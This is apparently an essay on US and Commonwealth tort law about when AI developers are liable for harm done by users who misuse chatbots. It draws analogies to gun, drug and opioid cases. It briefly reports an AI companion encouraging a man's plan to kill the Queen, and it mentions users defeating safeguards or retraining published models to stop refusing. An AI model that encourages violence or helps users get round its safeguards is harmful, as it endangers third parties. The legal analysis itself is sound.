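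Goldberg and Zipursky think these sections misdescribe the law. Under section 34, an unforeseeable murder excuses a careless car maker for the same reason that an unforeseeable sinkhole would, and the murderer's choice makes no difference. In practice, they argue, courts often protect remote defendants even when the crime was foreseeable. A federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertilizer maker whose product terrorists used in a bomb, and leading decisions rejected similar claims against gun makers. When courts hold remote defendants liable, Goldberg and Zipursky say, they rely on narrower grounds, such as knowingly helping the criminal or having a special duty to protect the victim.

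A developer would prefer to explain *Kush* by the school's custody of its pupils, since a developer has no custody of its users. But the school was not liable merely because it had to supervise its pupils. The court distinguished two earlier cases in which children were hurt at play, because neither involved anything dangerous on the property. A chatbot that gives a recipe for poisonous gas to anybody who asks is more like the unlocked laboratory in *Kush* than the play in those cases.

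### Careless users

A user's ordinary carelessness seldom ends a developer's liability. Under California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant who blames someone else's later misconduct must prove four things:

- The misconduct came after the defendant's own conduct.
- A reasonable person would consider it highly unusual.
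- The defendant had no reason to expect it.
- It led to a different kind of harm from the kind that one could reasonably have expected from the defendant's conduct.

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot for a strong drain cleaner, follows its dangerous recipe without reading the labels on the bottles, and poisons the family next door through a shared vent. The company would fail on at least the last three points, because people often skip labels and poisoning is a predictable result of a recipe for poisonous gas. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had clearly warned that the mixture could kill and the customer had made it in a crowded kitchen anyway. One California appeals court has held that extraordinary carelessness can be enough by itself to end liability, even if the risk of harm was foreseeable.

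Courts are more protective of party hosts. In a Canadian case that Goldberg and Zipursky discuss, an adult guest drank heavily at a bring-your-own-beer party and crashed on the way home, and one of the people he injured sued the hosts. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the hosts, regardless of what they could have foreseen, because a guest "does not park his autonomy at the door." Most American courts agree. The hosts had not supplied the beer, but the company in the drain example supplied the recipe, so it has less claim to this protection.

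### Crimes against someone else

When the user committed a crime, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would likely take advantage of the situation to commit "this type of act." As with the type of harm, the defendant can be liable without having foreseen the particular criminal or plan.

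A crime can be foreseeable even if ordinary people would not commit it. A California court pointed out in 1970 that ordinary people hardly ever respond to a situation by committing a serious crime. If that alone made a crime a superseding cause, almost nobody would be liable for failing to guard against crime. The defendant is excused only if the crime was unforeseeable.

This distinction matters a great deal for a chatbot with a large audience. The company can predict that some user will deliberately poison someone with the chatbot's help, although almost no users would. The crime is less clearly "likely" in the sense of section 448, because every maker of a popular product can predict that some customer will misuse it.

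Some car buyers will foreseeably drive badly and some gun buyers will foreseeably misuse their guns. In a comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, the third Restatement says it would be "troublesome" to send all the resulting claims against retailers to juries. It says judges should first consider, as a question of duty, whether public policy supports that class of claims. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid licenses.

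The man with the bucket did something deliberately wrong, but he was only careless about injuring his neighbor, since he expected nothing worse than a smell. Under section 449, it should not matter how a court classifies his act. Developers test answers about household chemicals to keep people from breathing poisonous gas, and it is easy to foresee that someone who wants to make a stink might ask about mixing them. Even if he had wanted to poison the neighbor, the company should still be liable, provided that deliberate poisoning was one of the dangers that made skipping the tests careless.

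The developer has an even weaker claim that the crime was independent if the chatbot encouraged it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told an AI companion in 2021 that he was an assassin whose purpose was to kill the Queen. The companion called this "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Police found him on royal grounds with a crossbow and arrested him, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime.

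### Suicide

When a user dies by suicide, the intervening act is the victim's own. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they saw it as the person's choice (Hemphill, 2021, *The Suicide Rule*). A dissenting judge in Nevada, whose opinion Casemine summarizes, listed three exceptions: the defendant had custody or control of the person, an irresistible impulse caused the suicide, or the defendant acted intentionally. A careless developer would rarely have custody of a user, so the family would usually have to prove an irresistible impulse.

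*Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025), a post on a tort law blog, reports that the traditional suicide rule still prevails but that more courts now think it should be abandoned. In *Bourne v. Valdes* (2025), the Nevada Supreme Court considered a malpractice suit against a doctor who had allegedly prescribed a dangerous combination of drugs and stopped one of them too abruptly. The majority held that the patient's suicide would end the doctor's liability only if it was not a reasonably foreseeable result of the doctor's negligence.

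Families can still lose under the ordinary test. In *Cotten v. Wilson* (2019), a woman staying alone in the defendant's home killed herself with a gun he had left unsecured. The Tennessee Supreme Court ruled for him because the evidence was not enough to establish that her suicide was reasonably foreseeable.

An AI developer's position is closer to that of Amazon, which sold a toxic chemical to four people who used it to end their lives. Their families sued. In 2024 the Washington Court of Appeals ordered their claims dismissed, reasoning that sellers have no duty to protect buyers from intentional misuse and that suicide breaks the chain of causation. The state's supreme court reversed that decision in February 2026, in *Scott v. Amazon.com*, holding that Amazon had to take reasonable care in selling the chemical and that a jury should decide whether suicide was a foreseeable consequence.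 The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, followed this ruling in March and revived other negligence claims against Amazon, without saying whether they would succeed.

Amazon had said that it could not know which customers were vulnerable. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows "Suicide Kit" Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) reports that the privacy organization told the court that Amazon's extensive tracking of consumers contradicted this. The argument is stronger against a company whose users tell its chatbot what they are thinking, as families allege users did in the suits described later. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges might set a high bar for claims that a model supplied dangerous information, but would not shield a developer that failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress.

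### Getting around safeguards

Some users obtain dangerous answers only by defeating the controls meant to prevent such answers. A developer can argue that such a user is more like a burglar than a customer. Under a moderate version of this argument, the developer would escape liability only if the circumvention was sophisticated, not if an amateur succeeded on the first attempt.

Injured people can reply that developers expect users to attempt misuse. Leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for misuse, and a company has little reason to build safeguards against misuse it doesn't expect. Under section 449, the kind of misuse that safeguards are meant to stop is not a superseding cause.

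The wrongdoer's sophistication matters mostly at other stages of the case. If the Buffalo school had kept its chemicals in a good locked cabinet and an expert thief had opened it, the school would win because it had taken reasonable care. If it had bought a cheap lock when it should have bought a good one, the claim would fail for lack of factual cause, because the thief could have opened either. But if the school had left the cabinet open, the thief's expertise would not excuse it.

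The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get around its safeguards to obtain poison recipes, and the $200,000 filter would stop 950 of them. A company that carelessly went without the filter should be liable for injuries caused by the 950, but not for those caused by the other 50, who would have succeeded anyway. A separate rule excusing developers when users get around safeguards in sophisticated ways would therefore add little.

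Krook proposes criminal offenses for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, along with strict liability offenses for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. The two proposals are compatible because the law can punish a user without excusing a developer who failed to guard against the misuse.

### What changes when the company knows about the user

A developer is in a weaker position if it knew that a particular user was dangerous. The closest established doctrine is negligent entrustment, under which someone who controls a dangerous thing, almost always a car or a gun, is liable for letting a person they know to be unfit use it. In some states, having reason to know is enough.

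Goldberg and Zipursky explain that this liability depends on continuing control over the thing, which is why most states that have considered the question do not apply it to outright sales and gifts. Vermont's supreme court went further in 1989. A woman had given her grandnephew money for a car, knowing that he abused drugs or alcohol, had no license and had failed several driving tests. The court allowed a passenger he had injured to sue both her and the car dealer. Goldberg and Zipursky place this result at or beyond the fringes of the doctrine.

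A company that runs its own chatbot is more like someone who lends a car every morning than someone who sells one, because it can close any account at any time. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control. In either case, a court would have to extend negligent entrustment beyond cars and guns, and it might hesitate to call a chatbot used mostly to draft emails dangerous.

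A company's knowledge about a particular user also changes the ordinary *Carroll Towing* calculation. Suppose one user in 50 million will use the chatbot this year to cause a serious poisoning, with a loss of $5 million. The expected loss from a user about whom the company knows nothing is ten cents, so the company need not investigate everyone. Suppose instead that the man had told the chatbot he wanted his neighbor dead, an automated monitor had flagged the conversation, and an employee had read it. If these facts raise the chance of a poisoning to one in 1,000, the expected loss is $5,000, while suspending the account might cost $50.

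If no employee read the flag, the case is harder to judge and raises the question of constructive knowledge. A jury could easily find that a company that built a monitor and ignored its warnings should have known about the man. If the company had no monitor, the neighbor would have to show that a reasonable developer would have had one.

### Dividing the damages

If the man's act is not a superseding cause, the company does not necessarily have to pay for everything. Under comparative fault, the jury gives each wrongdoer a percentage of the blame. Suppose the neighbor lost $500,000 in medical costs and wages and the jury awards another $300,000 for pain and suffering. It assigns 70% of the fault to the man, who has no money, and 30% to the company. What the company pays depends on the state's rule:

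| Rule | The company pays |
|---|---|
| The man's act is a superseding cause | $0 |
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $240,000 |
| California: each defendant can owe all the financial losses, but only its own share of pain and suffering | $590,000 |
| Each defendant can owe the whole amount | $800,000 |

The neighbor could therefore defeat the superseding cause defense and still collect less than a third of the losses. Appeals courts may also leave the percentages of fault unchanged. Marshall Dennehey's *Appellate Court Affirms State Liability in Intersection Crash*, a law firm's summary of a 2025 decision, describes a motorcyclist who sued New York State after another driver hit him at an intersection. The appeals court held that the driver's carelessness was not a superseding cause, but declined to change the trial court's division of fault.

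Injured users face a stricter rule in many states. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, about two-thirds of states use a "modified" system, in which a plaintiff with too large a share of the fault recovers nothing. Suppose a customer poisons himself, loses $1 million, and is 60% to blame. He recovers $400,000 in a "pure" comparative fault state such as California, but nothing in a modified state. If he and the defendant are equally at fault, he recovers $500,000 in some modified states and nothing in others, which require the plaintiff's share to be smaller than the defendant's.

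Goldberg and Zipursky see the popularity of modified comparative negligence as evidence that the law still gives decisive weight to some people's own choices, even foreseeable ones. A defendant could try to use the percentages of fault to bring back the traditional rule against liability for suicide. South Carolina's supreme court has made that harder in an opinion by Justice Few, which applied ordinary proximate cause principles to suicide and held that comparative negligence does not cover a plaintiff's non-tortious acts that make an injury worse.

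### The case against liability for all misuse

A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by making developers strictly liable for all harm from misuse, but Ramakrishnan argues that this would go much too far. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner later breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet, or it might help people send email so efficiently that a criminal spreads more malicious software. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing a model that made the crime possible.

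The economic argument for limiting liability for misuse is that the developer of a general-purpose model does not capture all the model's benefits. Suppose a feature that answers questions about safe doses of medicine is worth $100 million a year to society, earns its developer $10 million, and leads to $20 million of harm through misuse. Society is $80 million better off with the feature, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million a year, so it would withdraw the feature or make the model refuse too many questions. In a negligence case, the developer would pay only if it acted unreasonably in offering the feature or omitting some precaution.

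Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not keep the medicine feature available, because the developer could withdraw it, avoid $20 million in damages, and still collect the subsidy. A subsidy for each useful capability might work, but it would take great expertise to run, and legislatures are unlikely to create one. A narrower proposal would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Negligence law would still govern most misuse, and Ramakrishnan expects the line to be hard to draw, for instance between carrying out a cyberattack and finding flaws in code.

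Ramakrishnan thinks exempting developers from all liability for misuse is equally indefensible. But because even negligence suits can discourage useful products, Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early. Early dismissals would again hurt plaintiffs who have not yet seen the company's records.

The argument about benefits is strongest when a developer can be sure of preventing a crime only by withholding something valuable, such as programming lessons, and weakest when a cheap filter would be enough.

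## How did courts treat gun and drug makers whose buyers did the harm?

Gun and drug companies faced lawsuits over other people's misconduct long before AI developers did. They sell lawful products knowing that some buyers will misuse them. Because they usually sell through other businesses, they can argue that the harm happened several steps removed from their own sales. Judges have seldom doubted that such harm was foreseeable, but they have disagreed about whether foreseeability was enough to make the companies liable.

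### Guns that nobody could trace

According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Judge Leads Gun Liability Panel* (2005), *Hamilton v. Beretta* began in 1995, when relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers. They argued that the makers had distributed guns so carelessly that they fed an illegal market supplying criminals and minors, not that the guns were defective. Only one of the guns was found, so the trial judge let the jury use market-share liability, under which each maker pays in proportion to its share of national sales when nobody can tell whose product did the harm.

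Hausman recounts in a firearms trade magazine that in 1999 a jury found that Beretta, Taurus and American Arms had failed to take reasonable care to keep their handguns from criminals and minors. The jury awarded damages to Stephen Fox, who was permanently disabled in a shooting at 16, and to his mother. The three companies together owed about 13% of the award.

On appeal, the federal judges asked New York's highest court whether the makers had owed the victims a duty of care in marketing and distributing their guns, and whether market-share liability was proper. In 2001 the court answered no to both. It did not deny that gun crime is foreseeable, but held that foreseeability determines only the scope of a duty, not whether one exists. A defendant ordinarily has a duty to control someone else's conduct only if its relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim puts it in the best position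 to prevent the harm, as a parent's relationship with a child does. A handgun, by contrast, passed from the maker to a licensed distributor and then to a shop, and often through later owners or a thief, before it reached a criminal.

The plaintiffs also had no evidence that the gun that injured Fox came from a dealer that its maker could have stopped supplying. If the court had imposed a duty without that link, the makers would have owed it to every victim of gun crime. The Second Circuit applied this answer in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001), and the plaintiffs lost their verdict.

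New York's judges left room for a stronger case, and a lower appeals court found one in *Williams v. Beemiller* (2012). A young man shot by a gang member in Buffalo alleged that the maker, distributor and dealer knew the gun used in the shooting was headed for the criminal market when they sold it to a straw purchaser (someone who buys guns for a person who cannot lawfully buy them). The court, as quoted in New York Appellate Digest, contrasted the case with *Hamilton*, in which the plaintiffs could not connect particular makers with particular criminals.

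The Ninth Circuit's *Ileto v. Glock Inc* (2003) also concerned a gun with a known history. In August 1999 a man whom federal law barred from owning guns wounded five people at a Jewish community center near Los Angeles, then killed Joseph Ileto, a mail carrier. According to the victims' complaint, a distributor had shipped one of the man's guns, a Glock, to the police department of Cosmopolis, Washington. Within a week the police decided it was too small for large hands and exchanged it through a local dealer who had once been a reserve officer. The dealer sold it to a self-described collector, who sold it to another collector at a gun show in Spokane, where the gunman allegedly bought it. Neither collector had a license, so neither had to check buyers' backgrounds.

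The victims alleged that Glock encouraged police departments to trade in guns early so that it could resell them to civilians at a markup. They also alleged that the federal firearms agency had told the makers which of their sales channels kept supplying criminals, and that the makers went on using them. The trial judge dismissed the suit. The Ninth Circuit, predicting how California's courts would rule, revived the claims against the makers and the distributor of the two guns that the man had allegedly fired. It upheld the dismissal of the claims against the companies that made his other guns.

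One judge dissented, treating the suit as a disguised complaint about the product itself. California's supreme court had rejected such a complaint in 2001, when victims sued a pistol's maker for selling it to the general public at all. The majority in the Glock case thought it was a different wrong to distribute a sound product through channels the maker knew were bad. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the plaintiffs had not yet proved that Glock knew this about its channels.

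### What Congress changed

Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA). As the Ninth Circuit described it in *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), the act requires judges to immediately dismiss a suit against a federally licensed gun maker or seller if the harm resulted from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of the gun, unless the suit fits an exception. The act applied even to suits already in progress.

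Under the most contested exception, a suit can proceed if the company knowingly broke a state or federal law "applicable to the sale or marketing of the product" and thereby proximately caused the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception because the victim must identify a separate violation. Other exceptions cover negligent entrustment by a seller and injuries from defective guns. Under the defect exception, however, if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, that act counts as the sole proximate cause. Congress thus made the crime a superseding cause even if the defendant should have foreseen it, which departs from the usual rule.

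Ileto's family and the other victims relied on the predicate exception. California has codified its general negligence rule, so they argued that carelessness itself violated a statute applicable to gun sales. The Ninth Circuit thought this read "applicable" too broadly, like including the laws of physics in a list of the rules applicable to basketball. Glock and its American distributor won, but the claim against a Chinese manufacturer survived because that company had no federal license and PLCAA did not protect it. The two manufacturers were accused of the same carelessness, and the difference in outcome had nothing to do with foreseeability.

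In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court allowed part of a suit over the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School to proceed. Representatives of nine of the dead had sued companies that made, distributed and sold the killer's rifle, which his mother had bought lawfully. The court rejected their negligent entrustment claim because they had not alleged that the seller had reason to think she would misuse the gun. Their broader argument, that no civilian should have such a rifle, did not make up for the missing allegation.

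But the court let them argue that the companies had violated Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices by marketing the rifle to civilians for criminal purposes. The majority accepted that law as a predicate statute because it regulates advertising. The length of the sales chain mattered less under this theory, since an advertisement can reach the killer without passing through a distributor, a shop or his mother. The majority warned that proving the advertisements had influenced him might be a "Herculean task." The case settled for $73 million before any jury tried it, and PropertyCasualty360 (2022) reported that the settlement might widen the use of such laws.

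### What the Supreme Court decided in Mexico's suit

Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers for the cartels. To fit the predicate exception, it argued that the companies had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* explains that a federal appeals court had allowed some of these claims, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on June 5, 2025.

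In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Supreme Court held that Mexico's complaint did not plausibly allege that gun manufacturers aided and abetted dealers' violations. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had neither tied its claims to particular violations nor named the dealers who committed them. Instead, Mexico "merely faults the industry writ large" for practices that legislatures and voters had declined to forbid (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). Kagan added that failing to make independent retailers obey the law does not make a manufacturer their accomplice.

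The companies had also asked the justices to rule that the cartels' crimes were too remote for proximate cause. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes that the Court found it unnecessary to reach that argument. A lawyer for an AI company therefore cannot cite the decision as a ruling that a foreseeable crime several sales away breaks the chain of causation. The decision also does not define negligence, which, unlike aiding and abetting, does not require a person to take some part in a crime and want it to succeed. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting, the harder claim, only because PLCAA barred it from suing for ordinary negligence.

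### Cold medicine

The clearest ruling that buyers' crimes cut off a maker's liability is *Ashley County v. Pfizer* (2009), a case about cold medicine. Methamphetamine cooks extract pseudoephedrine from ordinary decongestants. A group of Arkansas counties sued Pfizer and other companies for the cost of policing, jailing and treating people involved with methamphetamine. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suit. It said the cooks' crimes were enough by themselves to cause the counties' losses and were "totally independent" of selling cold medicine to shops. The court added that this would be true even if the companies knew that cooks were buying their products.

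That is much harsher than section 449's treatment of foreseeable crimes. But the counties sued under public nuisance, unjust enrichment and consumer protection law rather than negligence, and they were not seeking compensation for an injured person. The judges also worried openly about where such suits would end. They predicted that the next would be against farm cooperatives whose customers had failed to guard their ammonia, another ingredient, from thieves.

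An AI company would like to be treated as Pfizer was in *Ashley County*, but the neighbor's case is a poor comparison. Pfizer sold a decongestant, and the cooks had to know how to turn it into methamphetamine, whereas the chatbot supplied the knowledge. *Ashley County* fits better if a criminal asks a model to explain high school chemistry and later uses the lesson to poison someone.

### Opioids and the Huntington case

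Opioid makers and distributors made a similar argument, pointing to doctors, pharmacists and street dealers rather than the cooks, and courts divided. In December 2018 the federal judge in Ohio who was managing thousands of these suits let local governments' claims go forward. A month later a Connecticut trial judge dismissed suits by 37 towns and cities because the harm had passed through too many people to trace. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a large judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because the company had no control over its pills once it had sold them. In 2022 a federal judge found the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for contributing to San Francisco's epidemic.

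The fullest treatment of intervening acts comes from a suit by Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County against the three companies that distribute about 90% of the country's opioids: AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson. The claim was for public nuisance, but the plaintiffs still had to show proximate cause under the same test West Virginia uses in negligence cases. After a 2021 trial without a jury, Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors. He held that overprescribing by doctors, dispensing by pharmacists and diversion to illegal use were intervening causes that the distributors could not control.

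The Fourth Circuit set that judgment aside in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025). Under West Virginia law, a careless defendant remains liable for other people's later acts if those acts were reasonably foreseeable. The defendant must prove that a later act was the sole proximate cause and operated independently of the defendant's conduct. Faber had not asked whether the doctors' and dealers' behavior was foreseeable, or how it had interacted with the distributors' conduct.

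Two kinds of evidence made the interaction plausible, and the first was information available to the distributors. The top 1% of prescribers in the county accounted for more than 40% of its opioid pills in a given year. An expert testified, without contradiction, that the distributors had access to data that would have identified such doctors. A pharmacy had also sent AmerisourceBergen a list of them. Two doctors on the list together prescribed more than 24 million pills before losing their licenses.

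Federal rules required drug distributors to detect and report suspicious orders. Each company set a monthly limit for each pharmacy and reviewed orders that exceeded it. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders over the limit from one pharmacy and reported 16 of them, about 2%. The companies also often raised a limit when a pharmacy came close to it. AmerisourceBergen's formula itself let limits rise with orders, because it set each limit at three times the pharmacy's average over the previous four months. If a pharmacy that had always ordered 10,000 pills a month suddenly ordered 30,000, the most its limit allowed, its average would rise to 15,000, and recalculating the limit would allow it 45,000 the next month. A pharmacy that increased its orders steadily enough would never exceed its limit.

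The Fourth Circuit sent the case back without finding the distributors liable, and in November 2026 Faber ruled for them again. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) reports his findings that most doctors had prescribed in good faith under the medical standards of the time, and that the distributors "did not see individual prescriptions" but only bulk orders. He saw nothing unreasonable in filling orders that rested on good-faith prescriptions. *Cabell lawyers didn't prove opioid flood was a 'public nuisance,' judge rules* (Beck, 2026) quotes his view that the plaintiffs' case came down to the volume of pills. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Jenkins they will appeal.

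Faber's latest findings leave in place the Fourth Circuit's rule on foreseeable intervening acts, but they show that a defendant can win under it by persuading the judge that it acted reasonably given what it saw.

### The doctor in between

A doctor's role can also limit a drug maker's liability when nobody has committed a crime. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most states follow, the maker of a prescription drug satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. It does not have to warn each patient, because the doctor knows the patient and decides whether the drug is worth its risks. If the warning was inadequate, the doctor's decision doesn't protect the maker, unless the doctor would have prescribed the drug even with an adequate warning.

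A developer could invoke this reasoning if it sold a diagnostic model to a hospital and told the doctors accurately how often the model missed tumors. It would be of little use in the neighbor's case, because the man with the bucket had no expertise and no expert stood between him and the chatbot. West Virginia's highest court refused to adopt the rule in 2007, partly because drug makers now advertise directly to patients, but the legislature imposed it in 2016. A company that markets a medical chatbot to the public would invite the same objection.

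*T.H. v. Novartis* (2017) concerned how far a drug maker's duty extends when harm is foreseeable. In 2007 a doctor prescribed terbutaline, an asthma drug, to hold off early labor in a woman pregnant with twins. The twins later developed autism, and they alleged that the drug had damaged their brains and that its label should have warned of the danger. Their mother had taken a generic version, while Novartis had made only the brand-name drug and had sold the brand in 2001.

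The California Supreme Court held that the twins could still sue Novartis for negligence. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand, so whoever writes the brand's label also writes the warning that generic users receive. The judges were unanimous on that point. They also held, by four votes to three, that selling the brand did not end Novartis's responsibility for a warning that had been inadequate while Novartis controlled it, because Novartis could expect its successor to leave the label unchanged.

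Most courts elsewhere have refused to hold companies liable for a competitor's product. The California court based the duty on control as well as foreseeability. Unlike the generic makers, Novartis could have changed the label. A 2011 US Supreme Court decision had also made it nearly impossible to sue generic makers over their warnings, so the twins might otherwise have had no one to sue.

### Tracing the harm to its source

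A long chain of sellers helped the defendants in *Hamilton* and *Ashley County*, but its length does not explain the results. The Glock in *Ileto* passed through a distributor, a police department, a dealer and two collectors, but the claim still survived. Ileto's lawyers could trace every transfer, while Fox's lawyers in *Hamilton* could not identify the maker of the gun in that case.

The neighbor can trace the injury to the developer with little trouble because the chatbot is a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers. The man with the bucket is the only person in the chain between the company and the injury. If another business builds the chatbot on the developer's model, the chain is longer, but both companies will normally have records of who sent what to whom.

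When a model's weights can be downloaded, the chain from developer to user can look like the one in *Hamilton*. A developer publishes the weights, a hobbyist retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, someone else packages the altered version as an app, and the man runs it on his laptop. If he deletes the app, the neighbor may be unable to prove which model gave the recipe. Suppose five downloadable models could have done it, and the most popular has 40% of the users. On those figures alone, each developer's model is probably not the one he used, and New York's judges refused to let market shares replace proof of who made the gun. If the man kept the file, however, its contents may identify the original developer better than most bullets identify a manufacturer.

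### Knowing which buyers are dangerous

Defendants' general knowledge that some buyers are criminals did little to help the plaintiffs in *Hamilton*, *Ashley County* or Mexico's suit. Defendants' knowledge of particular buyers or sellers did help the plaintiffs in *Beemiller* and *Ileto*. It also mattered in Huntington, where the judges disagreed about what kind of knowledge counts. The Fourth Circuit stressed data that the distributors could have consulted, while Judge Faber stressed prescriptions that the distributors never saw.

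The developer of a hosted chatbot has better information than any of these defendants. A distributor sees an order for 30,000 pills and has to guess where they will go, but the company whose chatbot the neighbor used received a message from a man who wanted to drive somebody out of an apartment. Employees can't read millions of conversations, but software can scan them, and a company that already scans them for other purposes will have trouble arguing that it could not have noticed the neighbor's.

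Some developers promise business customers that they will not keep their conversations. Such a developer is closer to a distributor handling bulk orders, though it may still see how much each customer uses the model and whether its filters keep blocking requests from one account. The Huntington evidence also suggests that a plaintiff's lawyer should ask for records of how the developer monitored customers and handled alerts. A monitoring system that tolerates more from a customer the more that customer misbehaves, or a team that closes 98% of its alerts without action, would look as bad for a developer as it did for AmerisourceBergen.

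A developer that publishes its model's weights receives no messages from users. It resembles Pfizer, which knew that methamphetamine cooks bought its cold medicine but not which customers were cooks. The developer can still learn of specific misuse in other ways. For example, researchers might tell it that a version stripped of safeguards is circulating on a particular site and that people are using it to plan poisonings. What the developer must do then depends on what it can still do, which may be only to ask the site to remove the file.

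### The power to refuse

New York judges required proof that the gun makers were realistically in a position to prevent the shootings. Oklahoma judges stressed that Johnson & Johnson could not control its pills after selling them. Drug distributors, by contrast, could hold a suspicious order and were expected to under federal rules.

A company that hosts its chatbot can refuse an answer, or slow down or close an account, even in the middle of a conversation. It can therefore hardly use the argument that defeated Fox, that the maker had no practical way to stop the person who did the harm.

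A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives up most of that power, because it cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied. Defendants will argue that this makes them like the gun makers, but they chose to publish while they still had full control. The neighbor's lawyer should therefore focus on what the developer did before release, including whether it tested how easily users could strip out the safeguards and whether it considered removing dangerous material from the training data so that users could recover less of it.

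Suppose removing that material would cost $1 million, and the developer expects the published model to lead to two serious poisonings, at $5 million each, before people stop using it. If removal would prevent half of that $10 million loss, skipping it is careless under the *Carroll Towing* formula. The developer can make this calculation without knowing who its users will be. But if a dozen other published models give the same recipe to anyone who asks, removal may prevent almost no harm, because the man would have used one of those instead. The claim may then also fail for lack of factual cause.

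Ramakrishnan also discusses staged and structured access, in which a developer releases a model gradually or only to selected users. A developer that could have done this before publishing a model would find it harder to argue that its only options were full control and no control.

The outcome may still depend on how the judge views duty. If the judge sees publishing the model as a failure to control strangers, *Hamilton* supports finding no duty. But section 7 of the third Restatement supports finding a duty if publishing the model created a risk of physical harm.

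*T.H. v. Novartis* gives plaintiffs another, narrower argument. The developer of a published model usually writes the documentation describing its dangers, and businesses that build on the model may rely on that documentation for years. If the developer knew that safeguards came off easily and left this out, someone injured through a later version could argue that the omission was the developer's own carelessness, as the twins argued about the drug label. The comparison is imperfect because federal law required generic makers to copy the brand's label, whereas anyone who modifies a model can test it and write a better warning.

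### Whether a legislature has spoken

Statutes explain several of these outcomes better than foreseeability does. PLCAA ended the claim against Glock that the Ninth Circuit had approved, and it required Mexico to prove aiding and abetting. In Huntington, the statute on controlled drugs instead helped the plaintiffs. It gave distributors a duty to look for suspicious orders, and the Fourth Circuit used that duty in judging whether they had caused the harm. The Sandy Hook plaintiffs needed a state law on advertising to fit PLCAA's predicate exception, and New York and several other states have since passed gun-industry statutes designed to fit it.

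No federal statute gives AI developers immunity like PLCAA's, though they may claim some protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms. No rule as detailed as the opioid rules requires them to monitor all their users, either. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, takes a small step in that direction by requiring operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Such a rule suits a company that runs a service and can see what its users write, but not a developer who only publishes weights and has no conversations to respond to. California's ban on the autonomy defense applies to both kinds of developer.

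The absence of a statute can help either side. Kagan treated legislatures' decision not to forbid the gun makers' practices as a point against Mexico, and a developer could make the same argument about publishing weights. An injured person can answer that Kagan was interpreting a statute that already restricted such suits, and that ordinary negligence law governs new products when no statute addresses them. Plaintiffs also have reason to choose their first cases carefully, since Congress can undo a win. The Ninth Circuit let Ileto's family sue Glock in 2003, and within two years Congress had barred the claim.

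## How did courts treat online platforms whose users did the harm?

In 1996, nine years before it protected gun makers, Congress enacted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law prevents courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service," such as a website or app, as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a dentist, the dentist can sue the user but not Facebook.

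The Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gives three conditions for Section 230 immunity. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else must have supplied the information. None of these conditions depends on foreseeability. If a platform has received a hundred complaints about a man who posts women's addresses and urges strangers to visit them, its staff can easily foresee an assault. But if a victim sues the platform for leaving his posts up, the platform should still win.

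Judges usually address the immunity at the start of a case, so many suits ended before the court considered what the platform should have foreseen. Most of the cases that reached that question concern something the company itself did, such as running a contest or designing a feature.

### A radio contest

California's highest court applied ordinary negligence rules to a broadcaster two decades before Section 230. In the summer of 1970 the Los Angeles radio station KHJ, which had 48% of the area's teenage audience, sent a disc jockey called The Real Don Steele driving around the city and announced where he was heading. The first listener to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash. Two teenagers who had arrived too late at one stop raced after him toward the next at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the center divider, where it overturned,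 killing the driver.

A jury awarded the driver's family $300,000 against the station and one of the teenagers. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict. Steele had testified that he had noticed cars following him before. The station objected that the contest had never injured anyone before, but the court said this "confuses foreseeability with hindsight," since it would mean the first victim of any danger could never recover. The teenagers' recklessness did not excuse the station, because the risk of such recklessness was what made the contest careless.

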